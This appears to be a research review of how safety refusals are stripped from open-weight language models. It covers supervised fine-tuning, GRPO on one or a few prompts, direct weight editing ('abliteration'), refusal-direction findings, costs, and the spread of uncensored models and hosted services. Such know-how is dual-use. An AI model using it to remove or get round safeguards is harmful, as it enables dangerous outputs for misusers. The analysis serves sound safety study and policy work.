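Light supervised fine-tuning left many refusals in place in the two Qwen models, while stronger fine-tuning removed most of them but ruined the models' arithmetic. Reinforcement learning with GRPO removed most refusals without ruining arithmetic. The team later repeated the GRPO run on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and its share of harmful replies rose from 1 to 79 per cent.

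However, the evidence for a strict trade-off is weaker than the paper suggests. With Ministral, the gentlest supervised run removed almost as many refusals as the strongest without lowering the model's mathematics score, although its general-knowledge score fell from 43 to 39 per cent. On HarmBench, the other test set, reinforcement learning beat the strongest supervised run on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by only one percentage point, 45 to 44 per cent. Its main advantage there was that the model stayed capable.

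Part of the gap may also come from the data. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, so the result depends on their quality, while training on scores uses answers the model writes itself. Someone with better examples might get better results from supervised fine-tuning than Feng and colleagues did.

Liu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for removing refusals. For the supervised runs, they used answers written by a larger model that already had its refusals removed. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the attack success rate reached 84 per cent with supervised fine-tuning and 97 per cent with reinforcement learning. The model's school mathematics score, originally 81 per cent, fell to 52 per cent with supervised fine-tuning and rose to 85 per cent with reinforcement learning. But supervised fine-tuning left the average accuracy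 of their two Qwen models almost unchanged, so the damage depends on the model as well as the method.

### Sixty-four requests without answers

In the same study, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on only 64 harmful requests, covering 16 kinds of harm, with no answers attached. The attack success rate then averaged 96 per cent across two test sets totalling 820 requests. A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success, so evasive replies didn't inflate the figure. For 50 replies that humans also rated, 96 per cent of the judge's ratings were within one point of the human ones.

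Training Llama 3 on ten requests gave a success rate of 89 per cent, which rose to 97 per cent with 64 requests and 98 per cent with 314. The best of four jailbreak methods reached 70 per cent on the unaltered model.

Models altered by supervised fine-tuning often kept their disclaimers or avoided a direct answer even when they produced harmful content, whereas those altered by reinforcement learning answered harmful requests as if they were routine questions. A test of refusal removal that searches replies for apologetic phrases can therefore count a harmful reply as a refusal.

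With DPO, Llama 3 reached only 42 per cent after training on the same 64 requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. It tended to repeat the request instead of answering. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between the two answers in each pair. Their result covers only one model and seems at odds with their own summary of Rosati and colleagues, in which DPO was one of the more destructive methods. It is stronger evidence that DPO can fail when there is very little data than that DPO is a poor way to remove refusals.

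Liu and colleagues then reversed the reward again to test whether the same 64 requests could teach refusals. This worked on a DeepSeek model that had no dedicated safety training, cutting its attack success rate from 29 to 0.4 per cent. For the Llama 3 model whose refusals the team had just removed, the rate fell only from 96.9 to 96.5 per cent, and the quality of the model's conversation dropped from 7.7 to 2.7 on a ten-point scale.

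The team concludes that simply reversing the reward doesn't restore alignment once it has been removed this way. One likely reason is that GRPO can reinforce only answers the model writes. The original Llama 3 sometimes complied, so the removal training had compliant answers to reward. The altered model almost never refused, so the reversed training had few refusals to reward. Supervised fine-tuning on example refusals wouldn't have that problem, and this experiment doesn't rule it out as a way to restore alignment.

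### One request and fifteen models

In *GRP-Obliteration*, a Microsoft study from February 2026, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues cut the training data to a single, fairly mild request that mentioned no violence, illegal activity or explicit content. They applied a variant of GRPO to 15 models from six families, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For each request, the model wrote eight answers, and a commercial OpenAI model scored them, broadly, on how fully they did what the request asked.

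The team compared the result with direct weight editing, which suppresses refusals without any training. To avoid giving a high score to a method that damages the model's abilities, they multiplied the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model answered) by the share of its original test scores that it kept. On this measure, training on the single request averaged 79 per cent and direct editing averaged 69 per cent. Training on a larger set of requests did only slightly better than training on one, at 81 per cent.

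OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is the most striking case. Training on one request raised its attack success rate from 13 to 93 per cent on Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of harmful request. The rate rose for nearly every kind, including ones remote from the training request. Direct editing raised it to 70 per cent. On StrongREJECT, which grades how far a reply complies, training on the one request reached only 46 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for training on the larger set and 18 per cent for direct editing.

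The average lead of ten points over direct editing is somewhat suspect, because the team tuned its own training for each model family but used edited copies that other people had already published. The copies of the four Ministral models were poor. Two got fewer than 2 per cent of school mathematics problems right and did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At least one of the other two appears, from its file name, to derive from an older Ministral model than the one it was used to represent.

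Without the four Ministral models, a rough recalculation from the paper's results for each model gives about 80 per cent for both direct editing and training on the single request. Direct editing did better on all four Qwen models and much worse on Llama 3.1. The study does establish that reinforcement learning was more consistent, since none of the 15 models it altered broke down as the two Ministral copies did.

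Those broken copies support Volkov's warning that a model with a high attack success rate may be producing gibberish. The classifier for one test set labelled about 90 per cent or more of their replies harmful, while the Sorry-Bench judge labelled 1 per cent or less harmful.

Training on one request left average ability close to the original, but the score for following precise instructions fell from 73 to 53 per cent in one Qwen model and from 59 to 25 per cent in a DeepSeek model. Training on the larger set of requests did less of this damage, which is a better reason to use it than the two extra points.

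Microsoft added in a public summary that the finding doesn't make current alignment methods ineffective, because they reduce harmful outputs in many real deployments. This claim is reasonable where a company runs the model and nobody is trying to alter it.

### OpenAI's test on its own model

The largest model in these studies is gpt-oss-120b. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI, its developer, removed its refusals in a test of what a capable adversary could do with the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a short additional stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to near 0 per cent, and with mild tuning the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

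OpenAI then trained the model further in biology and cybersecurity to see how dangerous it could become. The team assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. That budget covers the whole exercise, so citing it as the cost of removing the refusals would greatly overstate that cost. The paper gives no separate figure for removal.

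The test is useful because OpenAI had a commercial interest in the opposite result. It reported that a larger reasoning model with its latest safety training resisted the removal of refusals no better than the models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that academic teams mostly study. The paper gives neither the number of test prompts nor an exact refusal rate.

### GPU time, judges and failed runs

Feng and colleagues published the most useful cost figures. Their reinforcement learning runs took 1.33 GPU-hours for the 3-billion-parameter model, 1.67 for the 7-billion and 1.83 for the 8-billion. The supervised runs took 1.00, 1.50 and 1.83 GPU-hours for the same models. Reinforcement learning therefore took a third more GPU time for the smallest model and no more for the largest. At $10 per GPU-hour, again a deliberately high guess, the reinforcement learning runs would cost between $13 and $18.

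These runs took longer than Volkov's five minutes for a model of similar size, mainly because Feng and colleagues adjusted every weight while Volkov used LoRA. Reinforcement learning isn't the main cause, since they adjusted every weight in both kinds of run. Feng and colleagues list earlier supervised removals by other teams at 0.38 to 1.08 GPU-hours, with the LoRA runs at the low end.

The computing goes to different things in the two methods. Supervised fine-tuning reads existing answers a few times. Reinforcement learning has to write new ones, over and over, and have each of them judged. Liu and colleagues' 64 requests led to about 25,600 answers in the Llama runs, because the model returned to each request many times. If an answer averages 500 tokens, which is an assumption, that makes 13 million tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to write, six to train on and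 two for a judge of the same size to read:

(2 + 6 + 2) × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.3 × 10⁷) ≈ 1 × 10¹⁸ operations

This computation is ten times the estimate for a supervised run on 5,000 examples, but still about one part in 700,000 of the pretraining computation. An A100 working at 40 per cent of its peak would take two and a half hours, which would cost roughly $4 at $1.50 an hour. The real time and cost would be higher, because generating text one token at a time uses the chip inefficiently.

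Refusals that are harder to train away cost more to remove. Removing them from Qwen3, a reasoning model and the most strongly safety-trained of Liu and colleagues' five models, took about 200,000 answers, eight times as many. If its answers were also twice as long, the same arithmetic gives a cost of about $60.

The judge adds to the cost of training, by amounts that vary widely. Feng and colleagues' small classifier added little. Liu and colleagues used a judge with 8 billion parameters, as large as the models they were altering. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which studied how safety-trained models behave when they can game their reward, used an extra GPU for the judge in every run, though the runs lasted only 15 to 40 minutes on average. Russinovich and colleagues sent their answers to a commercial model, which charges by the token. They spread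 the work over several machines but don't report the hardware, the GPU-hours or what they paid for the judge. The claim that one prompt is enough therefore concerns the amount of data needed and doesn't establish how much the method costs.

Failed runs probably matter more here than in supervised fine-tuning, because whoever runs the training has to choose a judge as well as a model, and the training can go wrong while appearing to succeed. Liu and colleagues found that one overly aggressive run reached an attack success rate of 97 per cent early on, then collapsed, and the final model scored zero on both harmful requests and ordinary tests. Someone has to notice such a failure and start again, and the GPU-hour figures above don't include these failed attempts.

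Using reinforcement learning to train a model to refuse can cost far more than removing refusals, or only three or four times as much. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports 232 to 240 GPU-hours on A100s for a full cycle of safety training, or about $350 at $1.50 an hour. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports only five or six GPU-hours per run on H100s for models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, using LoRA and hosting the reward models on a separate machine.

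An attacker who removes refusals from a finished chat model does not have to teach a raw pretrained model to follow instructions. The compute this saves is a better measure of what the attacker gains. Feng and colleagues collected published figures for this training, which range from 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, about 270 to 1,400 times the GPU-hours used in their longest removal run.

### Whether a gaming card is enough

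None of these studies reports removing refusals by reinforcement learning on a consumer GPU, so claims that anyone can do this on a gaming computer are inferences. Feng and colleagues used two H200s, Liu and colleagues used four, OpenAI used its own training systems, and the Microsoft paper doesn't name its hardware.

Volkov removed refusals from an 8-billion-parameter model by supervised fine-tuning on a card with 16 GB of memory. GRPO has no value network, so its memory needs are closer to those of supervised fine-tuning than PPO's are. With LoRA and 4-bit weights, an 8-billion-parameter model leaves most of the memory on a 24 or 32 GB card free for the LoRA adapter, the answers being generated and a small judge model.

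Ordinary safety training has generally used bigger cards. *HarDBench* used one 48 GB card for a relative of DPO and two 80 GB cards for GRPO, both with LoRA. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a peak of 63 GB for supervised fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about twice what the largest consumer cards hold. These figures reflect the hardware the researchers had available and found convenient, and none of the studies tried to minimize memory use. The inference is plausible for models of up to about 8 billion parameters, but more doubtful for gpt-oss-20b, because a card that can only just run a model has little memory left to train it.

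A person without a suitable GPU can also use a commercial reinforcement learning service, in which the customer supplies the prompts and scores and the company runs the training on its own machines. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) used one such service and reports that subverting a model's safety training can cost as little as $20. In its test on gpt-oss-20b, the average harmfulness score rose from 0.25 to 79 out of 100 on HarmBench, and from 0.17 to 68 on AdvBench, a set of blunter requests. The company can, however, inspect the customer's scores and stop the run.

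## Why so little training is enough

Refusal training leaves most of a model unchanged, so removal has little to undo. It mainly changes how the model begins an answer, works largely through one direction in the model's internal activity, and leaves the knowledge from pretraining in place. Experiments support all three explanations, though some results don't fit them.

### The first few words

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An answer that begins "I cannot" will very probably continue as a refusal, because sentences with that opening usually do. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusal training takes advantage of this. It makes refusing openings likely and changes little else, which they call shallow safety alignment. (Qi also led the 2023 study that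 weakened refusals with 10 to 100 examples.)

The researchers first tested pretrained models that had no refusal training, and found that a few opening words could make them look safe. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the figure fell to 2 per cent. The same opening reduced the rate for a pretrained Gemma model from 85 to 1 per cent.

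They then did the reverse with the chat version of Llama 2, which normally refuses almost everything on the list. They supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. With five tokens supplied, 42 per cent of the answers were harmful, and with 40 tokens, 57 per cent. The model still avoided a harmful answer in more than 40 per cent of cases, so its training does affect somewhat more than the opening of an answer.

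Ordinary training methods tend to teach a model to refuse only at the start of an answer. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, and hardly anyone writes an answer that starts giving harmful instructions and then stops. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model writes. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises what would follow one.

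Fine-tuning on harmful examples acts on the same few words. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 such examples, the opening tokens produced the largest errors and therefore the largest corrections. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 22 per cent after two weight updates, 76 per cent after four and 88 per cent after six. They then repeated the training with a penalty on changes to the model's predictions, strong for the first five tokens and weak for later ones. The rate reached only 4.6 per cent, against 88.9 per cent without the penalty. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter, but the penalty would not protect an open-weight model, because anyone fine-tuning it could leave the penalty out.

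A different training method can make refusals deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of preference training with standard DPO on three models. The staged version suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly overall. Its average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

Qi and colleagues also trained a Llama 2 model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. Supplying harmful opening tokens then produced harmful answers only 3 to 5 per cent of the time, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the refusals, although often less completely. This suggests that the shallowness of refusal training only partly explains why so little fine-tuning can remove refusals.

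Fine-tuning can also make a model produce harmful content after it has begun to refuse. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on harmful examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. In 83 of its answers, the model began with a refusal and then gave harmful content. This happened even when a refusing opening was very likely: of the 32 answers where the model gave such an opening a probability of at least 90 per cent, 22 went on to harmful content.

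### The size of the change

The reward-and-penalty objective of RLHF-style training can be used to measure how little a model has to change. If the reward is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, the model that maximizes this objective has e^(1/β) times the original model's odds of complying, where β again sets the penalty.

Suppose a model answers 1 per cent of some class of harmful requests, and someone wants it to answer 99 per cent. The odds of complying must go from 1 to 99 against to 99 to 1 in favour, which is a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. A β of about 0.109 achieves this. The smallest possible divergence from the original model is:

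0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.99) = 0.98 · ln 99 ≈ 4.5

A nat is a unit of information like the bit, but it uses natural logarithms instead of base 2. The 4.5 nats equal about 6.5 bits, roughly the information needed to pick one item out of 90.

The divergence is per request and doesn't grow with the length of the answer. It is small because only the choice between complying and refusing changes. The original model would have complied once in a hundred tries, and the altered model writes the same sort of answer 99 times in a hundred. The divergence is larger if training also changes what the compliant answers look like. Supervised fine-tuning on answers the model didn't write does this, which may partly explain why Feng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found that it lowered mathematics scores more than reinforcement learning did.

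Now suppose the request calls for a ten-digit code that the model has never seen. A guess has one chance in 10 billion of being right. Raising that to 99 per cent takes about 22.7 nats, five times as much. A second code takes the same amount again because knowing the first doesn't help, but willingness to comply carries over from one request to the next.

Reinforcement learning also struggles to teach a model facts it lacks. If a model complies 1 per cent of the time, about 8 per cent of groups of eight answers will include at least one compliant answer. Eight guesses at the code would include the right one in only about one in 1.25 billion groups, so the training would almost never have a correct answer to reward.

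This arithmetic measures how much a model's output changes, and a small change in output isn't always easy to train. It also gives the same result for installing refusals as for removing them, so it can't explain why removing them takes fewer examples.

### Knowledge beneath the refusal

The calculation assumes that the model already knows how to answer. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, argue that this is often true, and that an attacker's fine-tuning then removes the refusal without adding any new ability. The reinforcement learning experiments with 64 requests or just one support this, because they supplied no example answers. The altered models answered from what they had learned in pretraining, which is what data filtering tries to limit.

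An experiment with an image generator suggests that the effect of training spreads less to other kinds of harm when the model lacks the ability to produce them. Russinovich and colleagues took a version of Stable Diffusion that its developers had trained to avoid harmful pictures, and applied the same kind of reinforcement learning using 200 prompts, all for sexual content. On new prompts of that kind, the share of harmful images rose from 56 per cent to nearly 90 per cent, and the results were similar with only ten training prompts. The increases were smaller and less consistent for violent and disturbing images, which the training had not covered. In the language models, by contrast, the effect of training on one request about fake news had spread to nearly every category of harm.

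The team's explanation is that a language model already has the abilities that its refusals hide, whereas the image model knows some harmful subjects only partly or not at all. The image model's safety training may also have suppressed some of those concepts instead of just discouraging their use. For the effect of further training to spread to a new category, the image model would then have to learn something new.

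If that is right, removing refusals takes little training only where the model already has the underlying ability. But the team offers this explanation as plausible and didn't test it, and the language and image models also differ in other ways. A language model can decline in much the same words whatever the subject, but an image generator usually returns a picture of some kind, so it may have no general habit of refusing for the training to remove. The image model also started at 56 per cent, so its safeguard was already weak.

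### One direction

None of this explains why training on a single request should change how a model responds to requests about unrelated subjects. The best explanation so far comes from studies of how models process requests internally. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, typically thousands, and each layer in turn adds to those numbers. The list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number, and researchers have found that directions in this space often correspond to concepts, such as sentiment or the language of the text.

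In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they erased only that direction from a model's activity, the model stopped refusing most of a set of 100 harmful requests. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

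If refusals on all subjects depend on the same direction, training that weakens it for one request will weaken it for others. This would also explain why LoRA's small add-ons are enough. Suppressing one direction in a table of weights takes only a single column multiplied by a single row, which is about the simplest change LoRA can express. Direct weight editing makes that change without any training.

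Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say they don't know what the direction means. It might represent refusal itself, or it might represent harm or danger, which would lead a model to refuse.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that three chat models represent harmfulness and refusal as separate directions. Harmfulness shows up most clearly at the last token of the user's request. Refusal shows up a few tokens later, at the formatting markers that mark the start of the model's turn. Leaving out those markers cut one Llama 3 model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96 to 59 per cent.

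To tell the two directions apart, the team gave the models harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked whether each one could cause harm. The models normally answered no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, but adding the refusal direction did not. So the refusal direction seems to push the model towards declining without changing whether it judges the request harmful.

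### What training does to the direction

Fine-tuning appears to leave the information about harm mostly intact. Zhao and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness direction. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples each, and the models then answered between 97 and 98 per cent of the harmful requests on a cybersecurity test. The team also trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones from the models' internal activity alone. Given one request of each kind, the classifiers ranked the harmful one higher more than 97 per cent of the time. Because the team trained new classifiers for the altered models, this result shows that the information is still there, but not that the models still use it in the same way.

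The information also persists while a model writes a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful content becomes easier to detect in a model's internal activity as the answer gets longer. The signal is clearest when the researchers insert, partway through the answer, the marker that normally opens the model's turn.

Russinovich and colleagues found a result that seems to conflict with this. They asked a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, before and after training it on their single request. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96. After training, the model rated 93 per cent of the requests lower and only 3 per cent higher, and the drop appeared across categories. The team suggests that the training changed a notion of harmfulness shared across subjects, rather than a separate tendency to refuse for each subject.

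The findings may be compatible, because a rating, like a refusal, is part of the model's output, and training changes that output. The internal information could survive but have less influence on what the model writes. The altered model's average rating was still well above the middle of the scale. The studies also used different models, and Tian and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning while the Microsoft team used reinforcement learning. Taking both measurements on the same altered model would help show whether the findings conflict.

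The Microsoft team also examined the refusal direction, this time in a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. They used a subspace of four directions instead of a single direction, and compared it before and after training. The average angle between the two subspaces was 29.2 degrees, where 0 would mean that nothing had moved and 90 that they had nothing in common.

To check whether this affected behavior, the team erased each subspace and tested the model on 42 harmful requests. Without this change the model refused all 42, so it was evidently the original model.

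| Change to the model's internal activity | Requests refused, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| Original subspace erased | 12 |
| Altered model's subspace erased | 26 |
| Original subspace erased, altered model's put in its place | 20 |

The altered model's subspace still performs part of its original function. This counts against a simple on-off switch, which would leave the refusal mechanism in place but disconnected, and against outright deletion, which would leave nothing to find. The same paper describes removal in language models as often acting like "a behavioral switch", which fits the outward behavior better than these measurements.

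The angle was measured in only one model, and any further training would probably shift a model's internal activity somewhat. Comparing it with the angle produced by the same amount of harmless training would make it more informative. But a separate study, *RefusalGuard* (2026), found a similar shift. It fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ten harmful examples and tracked the directions associated with refusal, which moved steadily away from their original position as the attack success rate rose. The paper concludes that the model doesn't merely stop using these directions, and that the general forgetting caused by any new training doesn't adequately explain the change.

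### More than one direction

Later studies have found that refusal involves more than a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages. They found cones, which are sets in which any mixture of a few basic directions also controls refusal. They also found independent directions, where interfering with one has little effect on another. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that one dominant direction governs refusal in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, while smaller ones, associated with things like role-playing and hypothetical stories, strengthen or weaken it.

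The number of directions matters most for refusals that have nothing to do with safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests, ranging from help with crimes to questions too vague to answer. Each set had its own direction. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The style of refusal differed, with some directions producing statements of policy and others requests for more information.

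Erasing the safety direction almost ended safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. These remaining refusals matter little to someone removing safeguards, because a model that declines for lack of information isn't withholding anything. Treating refusal as a single direction is therefore a good approximation when the aim is to remove safeguards.

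A single direction still only approximates refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the single-direction experiment and cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even five directions failed to capture refusal in general contexts in two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Training can adjust whatever produces the refusals, not just a few directions, which may be why reinforcement learning gave more consistent results than direct editing in the Microsoft comparison.

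### What remains unexplained

There is still no good explanation for why removing refusals takes so much less training than installing them. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls a model elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than the original alignment did, can return it to within a small distance of its earlier behavior. This definition makes the pattern precise but doesn't explain its cause. Pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens, may already incline a model towards compliance, so that removing refusals pushes it back that way. Consistent with this, the raw Llama 2 and Gemma models answered 69 and 85 per cent of harmful requests, respectively. But some altered models answer well over 90 per cent. Although these figures come from different tests, they suggest that removal may do more than restore the pretrained model.

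The link between the refusal direction and training on one request is also partly conjecture. A shared direction would explain why the effect spreads. The measurements on Gemma 2 show that the relevant subspace moves, but not that this movement caused the model to comply with requests about other subjects. They also don't explain why some models take more training than others. Liu and colleagues, for example, needed eight times as many answers to remove Qwen3's refusals.

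Most of the internal evidence comes from models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion, and they warn that their finding may not hold for larger or later models. OpenAI also removed refusals from gpt-oss-120b with a short stage of reinforcement learning, but its test did not show whether the mechanism was the same.

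## Direct weight editing and ready-made models

Most people who want a model without refusals do not need to train one, so the training costs given so far are an upper bound on what they have to spend. They can edit the weights with free software, download a copy that someone else has altered, or pay a company that runs one.

Direct weight editing usually works by weakening the refusal direction. It needs no training because the software calculates the change from how the model already responds to harmful and harmless requests. The press calls one form "abliteration."

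### The effort that editing takes

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four free editing tools on chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The fastest took about 2 minutes per model on an A100. The slowest, which tries many versions of the edit and keeps the best, took 30 to 110 minutes. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, editing a model costs between 5 cents and $2.75.

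Volkov trained the refusals out of a model of similar size in 5 minutes, so editing doesn't always use less compute than training. It does save other work, because nobody has to write or collect harmful answers, or choose a judge and watch for a training run that collapses.

One tool worked on all 16 models that Young tried, but another worked on only five. The tool that takes 2 minutes needs less than 8 GB of memory, which most gaming graphics cards have. The timings come from data-centre GPUs, so a home computer would probably take longer.

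Until late 2025, editing also took some knowledge of how language models work inside. A new tool then reduced the job to a single command, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs. Before the tool's release, people published about 89 newly altered models a month on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. In the four and a half months afterwards, they published about 338 a month, and the number of people or groups publishing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

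The tool accounts for most of that increase. 10a Labs attributes about 54 per cent of the newer models to it, or some 180 a month. The other 155 or so a month were made in other ways, and that number alone is still well above the earlier rate.

### What journalists managed to do

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had used the same tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3. The job took less than 10 minutes and required no specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' reprint of the article, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused.

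This is good evidence about the skill required, since a newspaper did the work without a research team. It is weaker evidence about time and hardware, because the article gives no model size, machine or refusal rate. Meta released Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, too many for any single consumer graphics card. In Young's tests, the same tool needed at least half an hour on an A100 for much smaller models. The journalists may have used a smaller version of the model, a computer with an unusual amount of memory, or a much shorter search for a good edit.

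A report that month by NPR, the American public broadcaster, also covered editing. WXXI News carried it as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. It describes a process that takes two lines of instructions and can finish within a few minutes. In the report, the chief executive of Alice, a company that tests the safety of AI models for their developers, makes the often-repeated claim that anyone with a $400 laptop can do this. The report gives no measurement to support the claim. A cheap laptop could plausibly run a small model that somebody else has edited, but much less plausibly edit a large one.

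The two reports aren't independent. Alice worked with the Financial Times on its tests of altered models, and gave NPR both the laptop claim and research on the tool's popularity.

### How many altered models there are

Published counts of altered models range from a few thousand to more than 12,000, mostly because they measure different things. NPR counted models on Hugging Face that were described as abliterated. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, in the news site Transformer, 11 November 2026) gives a figure for models with any of three labels. 10a Labs searched for more than 50 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and had a language model sort the results. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to find altered models among more than 700,000 on the site (*Consiglieres in the Shadow*).

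| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Date or period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | abliterated models | 2024 | about 600 |
| WXXI News | abliterated models | May 2026 | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | models under three labels | July 2026 | more than 6,500 |
| 10a Labs | original altered models | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | originals, repackaged copies, merged models and harmful datasets | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 12,360 |
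| Lin and colleagues | "uncensored" models | published August 2025 | 11,598 |

The rise from about 600 to over 6,000 is the best available sign of growth because both figures come from the same source and cover the same kind of model. The July figure covers more labels, so it does not show a further rise of 500 in two months. Neither figure includes every model altered by fine-tuning, because many of those carry none of these labels.

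Most of the 12,360 entries are copies. 10a Labs found 8,164 repackaged versions of altered models, about 2.4 for each original, usually compressed to run on home computers. Three accounts made 52 per cent of these copies. The copies matter more than the originals to someone who just wants to use such a model, because another person has already done both the editing and the compression. About 41 per cent of all entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and gaming cards.

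These totals are approximate. The language model that did the sorting rejected 30 per cent of the search results as irrelevant, and nobody checked its decisions against human ones. Lin and colleagues found nearly as many models about a year earlier, which suggests either that label searches miss many models or that Lin and colleagues' method included too many.

The tool's author told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. His figures are hard to reconcile with 10a Labs' findings, which imply that the tool had produced roughly 800 original models by early March, unless he was also counting repackaged copies.

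Download counts are a poor measure of the number of users, because one person or automated system can fetch the same file many times. Downloads are also very unevenly spread across models. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but the tenth most popular had about 2.6 million. The top ten therefore account for at least 14 per cent of the total, and a typical altered model probably has far fewer downloads than the average.

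Hugging Face removes some of these models. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October it took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. The developer who altered the model had advertised it for offensive hacking. Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same developer was still on the site in November, though users had to accept a page of conditions to access it. The developer claims that this version refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests.

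### Paying someone else to run the model

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits each, they take up 160 GB, five times the memory of the largest consumer graphics card, so a free download of an altered copy is of little use to someone with an ordinary computer.

Hosted services remove that obstacle. On 31 August 2026, a Palo Alto startup founded in 2025 launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards, Gizmodo reports. Customers can use it through a web browser or an API, according to SC Media's summary of TechCrunch's coverage. A co-founder said the purpose was to let cybersecurity defenders imitate attackers and keep pace with them. The company offers a moderation layer that customers can use to set their own limits, and said it was working on preventing violence, but it did not yet have robust identity checks.

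The startup attracted attention because of the model's size and hacking ability, but it wasn't the first to sell this kind of access. 10a Labs, whose data end in March 2026, describes an established company that sells "uncensored" models alongside mainstream ones. One costs $0.20 per million input tokens, so a 1,000-token request costs a fiftieth of a cent, plus a charge for the answer. The company commissioned another from a well-known maker of altered models, and says that model refuses 2.2 per cent of requests.

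Some people use altered models through applications, without dealing directly with a model or a company. 10a Labs found 1,643 publicly shared applications that use or recommend altered models. Of these, 110 mention a connection to the messaging service Telegram, where users need only send messages to a chatbot. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, again without a human check.

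A company that hosts an altered model could monitor its customers as the developer of a closed model can, but it decides whether to do so.

### From release to removal

In 2024 a high-quality version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 without refusals appeared publicly 20 days after the model's release, according to Volkov. Its maker had used direct editing. In 2026 the developer of the automated tool told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

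The second figure is a claim by the tool's author, who has an interest in its reputation, and it measures something different from the first. Volkov counted the days until a good version was available to everyone, while the tool's author described when he had finished his own. The newspaper didn't report which size of Gemma 4 he edited, how often the edited model still refused, or when he shared it. The delay has very probably shortened, but the two figures are too different to work out by how much.

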